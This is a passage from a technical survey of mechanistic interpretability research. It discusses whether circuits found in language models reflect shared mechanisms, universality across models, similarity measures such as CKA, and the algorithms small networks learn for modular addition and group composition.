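By contrast, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports a unique answer for attention heads. The study copied heads' activations from one sentence to another to test which heads carry the information that IOI depends on. In each of five models with GPT-2-small's design, exactly one pair of heads was enough. In GPT-2-small itself, no pair was enough, and it took three heads. Whether the answer is unique therefore depends on the unit and on how strict the test is.

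### Different circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of whether different circuits reflect different mechanisms. Its main task was copying, which the induction circuit performs. The model reads five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and should predict the target. The researchers could change the tokens without changing the task, because the same rule applies to any tokens.

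The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. All the words were lowercase, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, the researchers extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new words and sequences each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

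Their method, ACDC, tests the model's edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted input, in this case one where random tokens replace the five repeated tokens, and deletes the edge if the model's output barely changes. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing a circuit left the model with almost no accuracy.

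Judged by structure alone, larger models seemed to develop separate circuits for rare and common words. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words had more edges. In Pythia-1.4B, only 15.4% of the edges that appeared in any circuit were shared by all five conditions, compared with 65.5% in the smallest model.

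Makou and colleagues then ran the circuits on each other's inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on inputs from the two more common bands. Circuits from the more common bands reached 71.7% on inputs from the rarer ones, which the researchers attribute to the circuits for common words being smaller.

They also tested the edges that appeared in only one condition. If these edges had a special role in handling rare words, adding them to the edges common to all conditions should help more with rare words than with common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one condition's own edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others, which is 97% as much. In the other models, the gain on the other conditions was between 81% and 96% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

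In models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance. In the same models, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a sequence in one band to a sequence in another. At the best layer, the model then gave the answer from the copied sequence at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band. This result is stronger evidence for a common mechanism than the transfer of circuits alone, because it compares the information the model uses and not just the edges that carry it.

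#### What counts as running a circuit

The results depend on how researchers run a circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C. An edge-level evaluation keeps the signal from A to B and replaces the signal from A to C with a corrupted one. A source-level evaluation keeps all of A's output because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit, so it tests a larger subgraph than the discovery method found.

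Makou and colleagues compared source-level and edge-level evaluation on the edges common to all five conditions. Depending on the model, these edges reached between 51% and 99% accuracy in source-level evaluation and between 12% and 62% in edge-level evaluation. The gap was largest in Pythia-1.4B, at 85 percentage points. Source-level evaluation makes this small set of shared edges look almost complete, even though it needs additional edges that can differ from one circuit to the next.

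#### Could the method have found a real difference?

Finding that two circuits work on each other's inputs is little evidence that they are the same if the test would pass any pair of circuits. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

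The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and, choosing between two answers, averaged 58% accuracy on each other's data. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control is artificial, and a real model's mechanisms may be harder to separate. The study also covers only one model family and one way of varying the input. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and the shared core, but rare words did not have larger circuits. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge for all positions in the text together, so it could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. The researchers also did not look for differences between features inside a component. They found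 no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms at the level of edges, but the mechanisms could still differ at a finer level.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, objects that differing circuits are not always interchangeable. Mahale extracted IOI circuits from GPT-2-small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The median overlap was 4%, and the circuits' functional agreement was hardly better than chance. But a third of these circuits had just ten edges, whereas Makou and colleagues first checked that each of their circuits did the task reasonably well. Mahale's result is a reason not to assume that two circuits are equivalent just because researchers found both by accepted methods. It does not show that circuits that pass the same demanding test use different mechanisms.

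### One task, several mechanisms

The opposite case is a task whose examples only seem alike. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first mixed examples of addition with examples of entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in a given box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

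The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule. The IOI variants, for example, used sentences with two or three people. They extracted a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, in up to three models, and ran it on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than a margin for noise.

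Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One of the largest failures was in entity binding, where the Qwen2.5 7B circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. They occurred in IOI and entity binding, but not in addition or sequence completion. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The margin for noise came from resampling the test prompts, so it does not cover variation between repeated extractions of a circuit. EAP-IG circuits can be unstable, so this variation might explain some of the smaller failures.

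Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping examples by which edges matter for each one before extracting circuits. Their procedure cleanly separated examples of different tasks. For variants of one task, it was most useful on the seven clearest pairs and not consistently better than random grouping on the rest.

### The cross-transfer test

The circuits differed in both studies, but the two cases differ in whether a circuit extracted from one set of inputs still works on the other. If each circuit works on the other's inputs, the difference in their edges is not evidence of different mechanisms. If each fails on the other's inputs, by more than circuits from repeated extractions on the same inputs do, the model probably handles the two sets differently. If only one works on the other's inputs, researchers need to check whether one circuit is simply larger or one set of inputs is harder.

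Measuring how much circuits overlap cannot replace this test. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366 and mostly worked on each other's inputs. In the other study, the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed on each other's inputs had a higher median overlap, 0.45. The two studies used different models and methods, so their overlap figures aren't directly comparable, and no fixed level of overlap separates one mechanism from two.

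The cross-transfer test can also miss a difference between circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco et al., 2026) traces IOI circuits for individual prompts and finds that they fall into distinct groups. Across the groups, the same heads receive different signals and identify the right name in different ways. A circuit defined by its edges could still pass the test, since the edges would be the same. Researchers would have to exchange activations between the prompts, as Makou and colleagues did, to find out whether the signals are interchangeable too.

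### A baseline from within one model

Researchers cannot simply run one model's circuit inside another, because the circuit's edges connect components specific to the model it came from. They therefore often compare models by the structural similarity of their circuits, which is the weaker kind of evidence. To interpret that similarity, they need a within-model baseline, which is how similar the circuits are when extracted repeatedly from one model for the same task.

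For Pythia-1.4B on the copying task, that baseline is 0.385, so an overlap of 0.38 with another model's circuit would be about the same as the overlap between two circuits from Pythia-1.4B, even though it would look low. The repeated extractions have to vary in the same way as the comparison, so if researchers use new prompts for the second model, they should also use new prompts when they repeat the search on the first. The prompts must also have the same form for both models, or a difference between two variants of the task could be mistaken for a difference between models.

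An invented example shows how the baseline changes the conclusion. Suppose researchers can match the components of models A and B. They extract several circuits from each model, all with 100 edges, and calculate how many edges a pair of circuits shares on average.

| Circuits compared | Shared edges | Distinct edges in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from model A | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| Two from model B | 56 | 144 | 0.39 |
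| One from A and one from B | 58 | 142 | 0.41 |

With only one circuit from each model, the researchers would find that 42 of A's 100 edges have no counterpart in B, and might report that the models work differently. But two circuits from A also differ in 40 edges, and two from B in 44, so the comparison gives no evidence of a difference between the models. It does not prove that they share a mechanism either, because a method this noisy could miss a real difference. If two circuits from the same model had instead shared 90 edges, an overlap of 0.82, the overlap of 0.41 between A and B would be good evidence that their circuits differ in structure.

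## What it means for two models to share a circuit

Suppose a model does some task with two attention heads, L3H1 and L5H4 (head 1 in layer 3 and head 4 in layer 5), and a second model of the same design does it with L3H6 and L5H2. The two circuits could be identical even though the lists have no heads in common, because a head's number within its layer doesn't indicate what the head does.

### Why head numbers are arbitrary

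A layer adds together the outputs of its heads, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Let X hold the residual stream, with one row for each position. Leaving aside the rule that stops a position from reading later ones:

attention output = sum over heads i of softmax((XQᵢ)(XKᵢ)ᵀ/√d) XVᵢOᵢ

Here Qᵢ, Kᵢ and Vᵢ are the weights that turn the stream into head i's queries, keys and values, and Oᵢ are the weights that write the head's result back. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that exchanging all four sets of weights between head 1 and head 6 only swaps two terms of the sum, so the output stays exactly the same. This property is called a permutation symmetry.

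The 12 heads in a layer can be numbered in 479,001,600 ways without changing what the model computes. Training starts from random weights, so every numbering is equally likely. If two models learn the same circuit, with one head in each of two such layers, the chance that both head numbers match is 1 in 144.

The symmetry does not extend to layers, because layer 5 can read what layer 3 wrote but not the reverse. It is also more limited in many recent models, where several heads share one set of keys and values, so a single head can trade places only with others in its group, as *LEMON* (2026) notes.

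Each attention head has a second symmetry. Multiplying its query weights by any invertible matrix doesn't change its output if the key weights change to compensate. Two heads can therefore do the same thing with different weights and different queries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that only the products QᵢKᵢᵀ and VᵢOᵢ matter. The first determines where the head attends, and the second determines what it writes.

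So if the two lists of heads have none in common, that is no evidence that the circuits differ. L3H1 and L3H6 may both be previous-token heads that feed an induction head in layer 5. Or the second model may use the other induction mechanism, in which an earlier head copies a position instead. Researchers have to examine what the heads do to tell these cases apart.

### Strong and weak universality

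In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished strong and weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are underlying principles to discover, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In small networks trained on group operations, they found support for weak universality and evidence against strong universality.

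Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give similar definitions and add that the variation under weak universality might come from the random seed, the architecture and the training settings. For strong universality, they require similar tasks, data and training techniques. Circuits that differ only in how their heads are numbered must count as the same, because otherwise permutation symmetry alone would refute the strong claim.

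Weak universality has the opposite problem, because a vague enough principle fits every model. For example, all transformers use attention heads to move information between positions, but that hardly explains how they solve a particular task. Researchers can test weak universality when they can list the possible solutions in advance and then check whether a new model uses one of them.

Papers also define weak and strong universality differently. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms, even if they encode them differently, and strong universality to mean that their internal representations converge. Two models with matching representations but different circuits would support strong universality under this definition but count against it under the 2023 one. The older definition suits circuit research better because it requires circuits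 to match as well.

### Behaviour, representations, algorithm and components

These definitions are based on four things that models can share. Two models share behaviour if they give the same answers. They share representations if their activations organise inputs in the same way, for example by placing "Paris" closer to "Rome" than to "carrot". They share an algorithm if they reach the answer by the same steps, and they share components if corresponding parts carry out those steps.

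Models often agree on one of these without agreeing on another. GPT-2 and Pythia models can all complete the sentence about Mary and John, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that earlier studies found different circuits for it in the two families. Two models could also follow the same steps with different components, for example if one uses a single head for a step that the other divides among three.

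The best-known claim about convergence concerns representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and on different kinds of input, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". One of their arguments is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so more capable models have fewer options.

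Huh and colleagues tested the idea by giving captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item, they found the other items with the most similar activations in each model, then measured what share of these nearest neighbours the two models had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers leave open whether this reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

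Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that several common similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence on measures of overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) responded that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They linked all the items into a single tree by the shortest possible connections and found that more capable models agree more on which items are directly linked. Agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match.

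Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that measured agreement also depends on the number of items compared. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. The models agreed on broad categories but not on the finer structure within them. This drop matters less for language-model circuits, because agreement between models trained on the same kind of input stayed stable as the collection grew.

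### Same representations, different circuits

Even perfect agreement between two models' representations would not show that they share a circuit. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out for a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix to get a hidden layer, h = W₁x, then multiplies h by a second matrix to get its output, y = W₂h.

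For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel, but it can change the hidden layer a great deal. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden representations of a set of items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant, and the network still did its task perfectly.

Two networks can also have identical hidden layers and compute different things. Suppose both have a hidden layer with entries h₁ and h₂, but one outputs h₁ + h₂ and the other h₁ − h₂. Any comparison of the hidden layers will find a perfect match and miss this difference.

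Two models can have matching activations and behaviour without sharing a circuit. For example, two language models might both represent 47 and 63 in an early layer and 110 in a late one. One might add the digits column by column and carry the one, while the other combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of its last digit. The models would give the same answer, and their activations would match in both layers, but the circuits between those layers would differ.

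Similarity between representations can still be informative. Braun and colleagues show that networks whose output withstands small random changes to their weights must use representations that reflect the task. Low error on new data and resistance to noisy inputs don't require such representations. If training favours networks that withstand weight changes, we should expect some convergence.

Sun and Toneva use representations to detect whether two models share an algorithm without first describing it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is 1 if the variant and the other model are each closer half the time, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

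The researchers calibrated the method on transformers they had hand-programmed to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program scored 0.01. On the sentences about Mary and John, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model averaged 0.13.

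This is good evidence that representations can carry information about algorithms, but on the language task the method needed circuits that other researchers had already found to know which components it could safely alter. In Sun and Toneva's proofs, the strength of the conclusion also depends on how specific the algorithm is. If many different circuits count as implementations of it, similar representations reveal little about which circuit a model uses.

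### Trott's five axes

If head numbers don't carry over from one model to another, researchers need something else that could. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an approach from neuroscience. No two brains are wired identically, so neuroscientists compare cells by properties such as their function, their connections and the genes they express. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for circuits. Applied to the two models at the start of this section, they ask different questions:

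- Functional: do L3H1 and L3H6 do the same job, so that removing either one causes the same failure in its model?
- Developmental: did the two heads form at about the same point in training?
- Positional: are they in the same layer or, if the models differ in depth, the same fraction of the way through? Here both circuits use layers 3 and 5, so they match.
- Relational: do they interact with other components in the same way? For example, does the head in layer 5 read what the head in layer 3 wrote in both models?
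- Configurational: do their weights or activations have a similar geometry?

Induction heads do well on the first four. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, tend to sit at similar relative depths and always work with an earlier head. Trott says in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), his plain-language account of the paper, that he knows of no study that has tested them on the fifth.

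Trott tried out two of the axes, the developmental and the positional, on previous-token heads. The models were Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, each trained from nine random seeds, which makes 36 models in all. Each read ten English stories at 16 points in its training. For every head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that went from a token to the one just before it:

score = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + ... + A(n,n−1)] / (n−1)

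A(i,j) is the head's attention from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes to the preceding token.

In all four sizes, heads with high scores began to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all the models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher.

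Trott found that the layer where the heads appeared was much less predictable than when they appeared. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was only some tendency for them to form in the middle layers.

The models do agree in timing, but this agreement is easy to overrate. Most of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so the study could not date later changes precisely. The models also come from one family and learned from the same data, which may explain the shared timing. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, without removing or patching them, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models use them in the same way.

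### Whether function is enough

Trott considers the objection that the functional axis alone decides whether two circuits are the same, and he partly agrees. He treats function as the minimum standard, and probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. The other axes describe further ways in which circuits resemble each other or differ. Trott argues that if two circuits do the same job and also form at the same time, researchers can be more confident that they have found the same thing twice. He adds that different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, as in evolutionary biology.

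That last point is a reason to reject the objection more firmly than Trott does. Induction heads that match content pass the same functional test as those that match positions, so the test cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. The relational axis can distinguish them, because the two kinds of head receive different information from earlier layers. Matching function is enough to establish that a second model has a part that does a certain job, but an explanation of how the first model does that job carries over only if the relations between the parts also match.

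Another objection is that automated tools may soon find circuits in any new model, so nobody will need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would then have descriptions of many models but still need a vocabulary for comparing them.

### What the measures miss

Different measures of similarity can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) emphasises. Four measures are especially relevant to circuits.

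| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | Lists of components or edges | What the components do | Gives zero for identical circuits with different head numbers |
| Similarity of attention patterns | Where heads read from | What heads write | Matches heads with opposite effects |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | How similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs | Which components produced the activations, and how later ones use them | Gives high scores to models with different circuits |
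| Causal interchange | Whether one model can work with another's activations | How the first model produced them | The map between the models may do part of the work |

Researchers can fix Jaccard overlap by first pairing each head with its closest counterpart in the other model. The same matching problem arises for any score that compares heads across refits, including the stability score of Bali and colleagues. But every head has a closest counterpart, even in a model with nothing like it, so researchers need to check that the match is closer than chance would produce. The pairing also has the weaknesses of whichever measure of closeness they choose.

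Researchers often compare heads by their attention patterns, which have the same form in every transformer that splits text into the same tokens. But attention patterns reflect only the first of a head's two products, QᵢKᵢᵀ, so comparing them alone could pair a name mover head in one model with a negative name mover head in another, even though the two have opposite effects.

CKA avoids the numbering problem altogether. For each model, researchers record how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, and centre the resulting table so that its rows and columns average zero. If the two centred tables have entries Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ, then:

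CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score runs from 0 to 1 in its usual form. Reordering the activations, rotating them or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it, and the two models can have different widths. However, it applies to a whole set of activations, such as a layer's, so it cannot identify the circuit that produced them. For example, the networks that output h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ would have a CKA of exactly 1 in their hidden layers.

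Raw CKA values also need a baseline. If two models' activations were random noise, with d numbers for each of n inputs, their expected CKA would be about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 numbers per input, models with nothing in common would score about 0.5. Gröger and colleagues point out that scores are also inflated when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, a common practice that favours deeper models. They propose shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, repeating the whole procedure many times, and counting only similarity above the shuffled scores.

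Only causal interchange tests whether one model can use what another has computed. One form of this is model stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe. Researchers run the first layers of one network, pass the activations through a simple trained map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible at that point. An early study of image classifiers found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

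Stitching whole layers is still a coarse test, because the second model may be able to use the information regardless of how the first computed it, and the trained map may supply some of what is missing. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks remained functionally compatible even though their representations were misaligned. A test of a particular circuit would have to be narrower. In the opening example, researchers could replace the output of L3H6 with a translated output from L3H1. If the heads correspond, the second model should still do the task, and it should make the predicted mistake when the translated output comes from a corrupted prompt. The effect should also pass through L5H2. Passing this test would show only that the parts are interchangeable on the prompts tested.

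### Universal at what level, and in which models

In Trott's experiment, copies of Pythia-14M trained from different random seeds developed heads that attend to the previous token. These heads formed at about the same point in training but in different layers, so whether the copies match depends on which property is compared. Neither result shows what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

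Researchers can't say whether circuits are universal until they specify which models they mean, as well as what has to match between them. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its starting parameters and its training data, and a claim can generalise over any of these. A circuit could recur in every seed of one design and be absent from another developer's models. Testing the available models can't settle the broadest claims, because developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons, so these models aren't a representative sample of those that could exist.

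## Small networks whose algorithms are fully known

Researchers can train hundreds of small networks that differ only in random seed or only in architecture, instead of depending on the models developers release. If the task is mathematical, they can also run each network on every possible input, inspect all its weights, and compare what they find with procedures known to be correct. Nobody can do all of this with a language model, so claims about universality should be easiest to settle in small networks.

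The usual task is modular addition: adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clocks use p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols that carry no information about size or order, and it outputs a logit for each of the p possible answers. Researchers train it on some of the pairs and test it on the rest, so it can't do well on the test just by memorising the training pairs.

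### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. As Chughtai and colleagues describe it, the procedure has three steps:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle θ(a) = 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, ... winds around the circle before it returns to its start.
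2. The next layers add the two angles by multiplying cosines and sines:
 cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) sin θ(b)
 sin(θ(a) + θ(b)) = sin θ(a) cos θ(b) + cos θ(a) sin θ(b)
3. The output weights contain the cosine and sine of the angle for each possible answer c. Multiplying these by the results of step 2 and adding gives:
 logit of c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For a suitable k, that happens only when c is the right answer.

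With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1. The first row of the table gives the logits for all seven answers, and the other rows give them for the same sum at other frequencies.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
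|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| All three added | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A network trained from another seed might use k = 2. It would place 3 at 308.6 degrees and 5 at 154.3 degrees, and its runners-up would be 4 and 5 instead of 0 and 2, but c = 1 would still have the highest logit. Because 7 is prime, any k from 1 to 6 works, although k and 7 − k give identical logits. With p = 6, k = 2 would fail because answers three apart would tie. Networks can also combine frequencies, which widens the gap between the right answer and the runner-up, in this example from 0.38 with one frequency to 3.5 with all three.

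When p is prime, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another. For example, if a + b = c modulo 7, then 2a + 2b = 2c modulo 7, so a network that uses k = 2 is the same as one that uses k = 1 with its numbers relabelled. The network's random initialization and the random choice of training pairs must therefore determine which frequencies it uses.

### The general algorithm for groups

Chughtai and colleagues extended this account from modular addition to finite groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon. Their main example was S5, the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where the order of two shuffles usually matters. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle with the same combined effect.

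A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Irreducible representations are the ones that can't be split into smaller ones. For modular addition they are essentially the rotations of a circle, one for each frequency. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the general algorithm is:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
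2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c.

When c is correct, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For a rotation by θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, which matches the formula for modular addition apart from the factor of 2.

The researchers trained transformers and networks with a single MLP layer on seven groups, using four seeds for each combination of architecture and group. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five objects (S5) and of six, and the even permutations of five objects. In the S5 network they examined most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the other 15% did not increase the loss,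 but removing the more important of the two representations made the network worse than random guessing.

They concluded that all their networks used this algorithm, but with different representations. They trained 50 copies of the S5 network, which most often learned the "sign" representation, which records only whether a shuffle is even or odd, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Some copies learned different representations or more of them, and the order in which the representations appeared also varied. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLP networks, despite having more parameters.

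This is why the study favours weak universality, on which models share a family of solutions, over strong universality, on which they share the same circuits. Analysing one S5 network shows which representations another could use, but not which of them it uses. The S5 result is also more informative than variation in frequencies would be. For a prime p, the frequencies are interchangeable, so some variation is to be expected. But relabelling the shuffles cannot turn one S5 representation into another, so training could in principle have produced the same ones every time.

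### How much the random start decides

More recent work suggests the choice is less arbitrary than the 2023 results implied. Before training an S5 network, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026, *Grokking as a Subspace Search*) used only the group's multiplication table to calculate where its embeddings should end up. The sign representation can't be enough, because a network that represents only whether each shuffle is even or odd can get at most one answer in 60 right. The two smallest representations that are each sufficient have four dimensions, and the theory does not favour either.

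The same representation won in all 20 of their networks, even when the other had a larger share of the starting embeddings. The researchers could reverse the outcome by slightly increasing the losing representation's starting share, which is about 0.133 in a random start. Raising it to 0.15 changed the winner in three of ten runs, and raising it to 0.18 changed the winner in all five runs. They do not know why one representation normally wins.

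These results are compatible with those of Chughtai and colleagues, because networks can share a main representation and differ in the rest. Chughtai and colleagues counted every representation that correlated even weakly with the logits, whereas Jeong and colleagues asked which of two became dominant. Among the 20 networks with the same dominant representation, the median network had 90.5% of its final embedding in that representation's subspace, but eight had only 33% to 57% and still solved the task.

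Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that certain two-layer networks learn representations in a fixed order, which they call a form of strong universality. With the usual encoding of the inputs, smaller representations come first. By their formula, a one-dimensional representation has twice the priority of a four-dimensional one when the network combines two elements, and 16 times when it combines five. The smaller difference for two elements may be why Chughtai and colleagues, who used two, found no strict order. The proof assumes starting weights close to zero and a simplified activation function, and networks that learn representations in the same order may still end up with different ones.

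Theory has made more progress in identifying the possible solutions than in predicting which of them a network will learn. According to Jeong and colleagues, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) shows that each neuron in a two-layer network converges to one irreducible representation. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an open problem the probability that a network learns a given set of representations.

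### Clock and Pizza

The variation described so far is within one algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks trained on the same task can also use different algorithms. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59. In a transformer with ordinary attention, they found the procedure described above, which they call the Clock. It requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention can do. In a transformer whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, they found a different procedure, the Pizza:

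1. The embedding places the numbers on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b.
3. Later layers work out which line the midpoint is on, as if finding the right slice of a pizza, which gives:
 logit of c = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's formula. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it shrinks the logits when their points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. The Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. For 2 + 6, the right answer's logit is only 0.08 above the Pizza's next-highest logit.

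Networks can make up for this by using several circles. The Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's logit depends strongly on the gap between a and b, as it does in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Gradient symmetricity is high if small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect the logits in the same way. It was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network. The researchers then trained transformers with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the scores mostly shifted from Pizza to Clock, and the shift required more attention in wider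 models.

Neither algorithm covers all the networks. By the researchers' strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the study does not explain how these networks add. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network that has learned the symmetries of addition will arrange its embeddings along a closed curve. But the proof assumes that the numbers lie on a continuous loop, so it does not rule out these other arrangements.

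### The coset account

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) challenged the general algorithm for groups more directly. It repeated the experiments of Chughtai and colleagues on shuffles of five and six objects, concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, and proposed that they use a procedure based on cosets instead. In S5, the group of shuffles of five objects, one coset consists of the 24 shuffles that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

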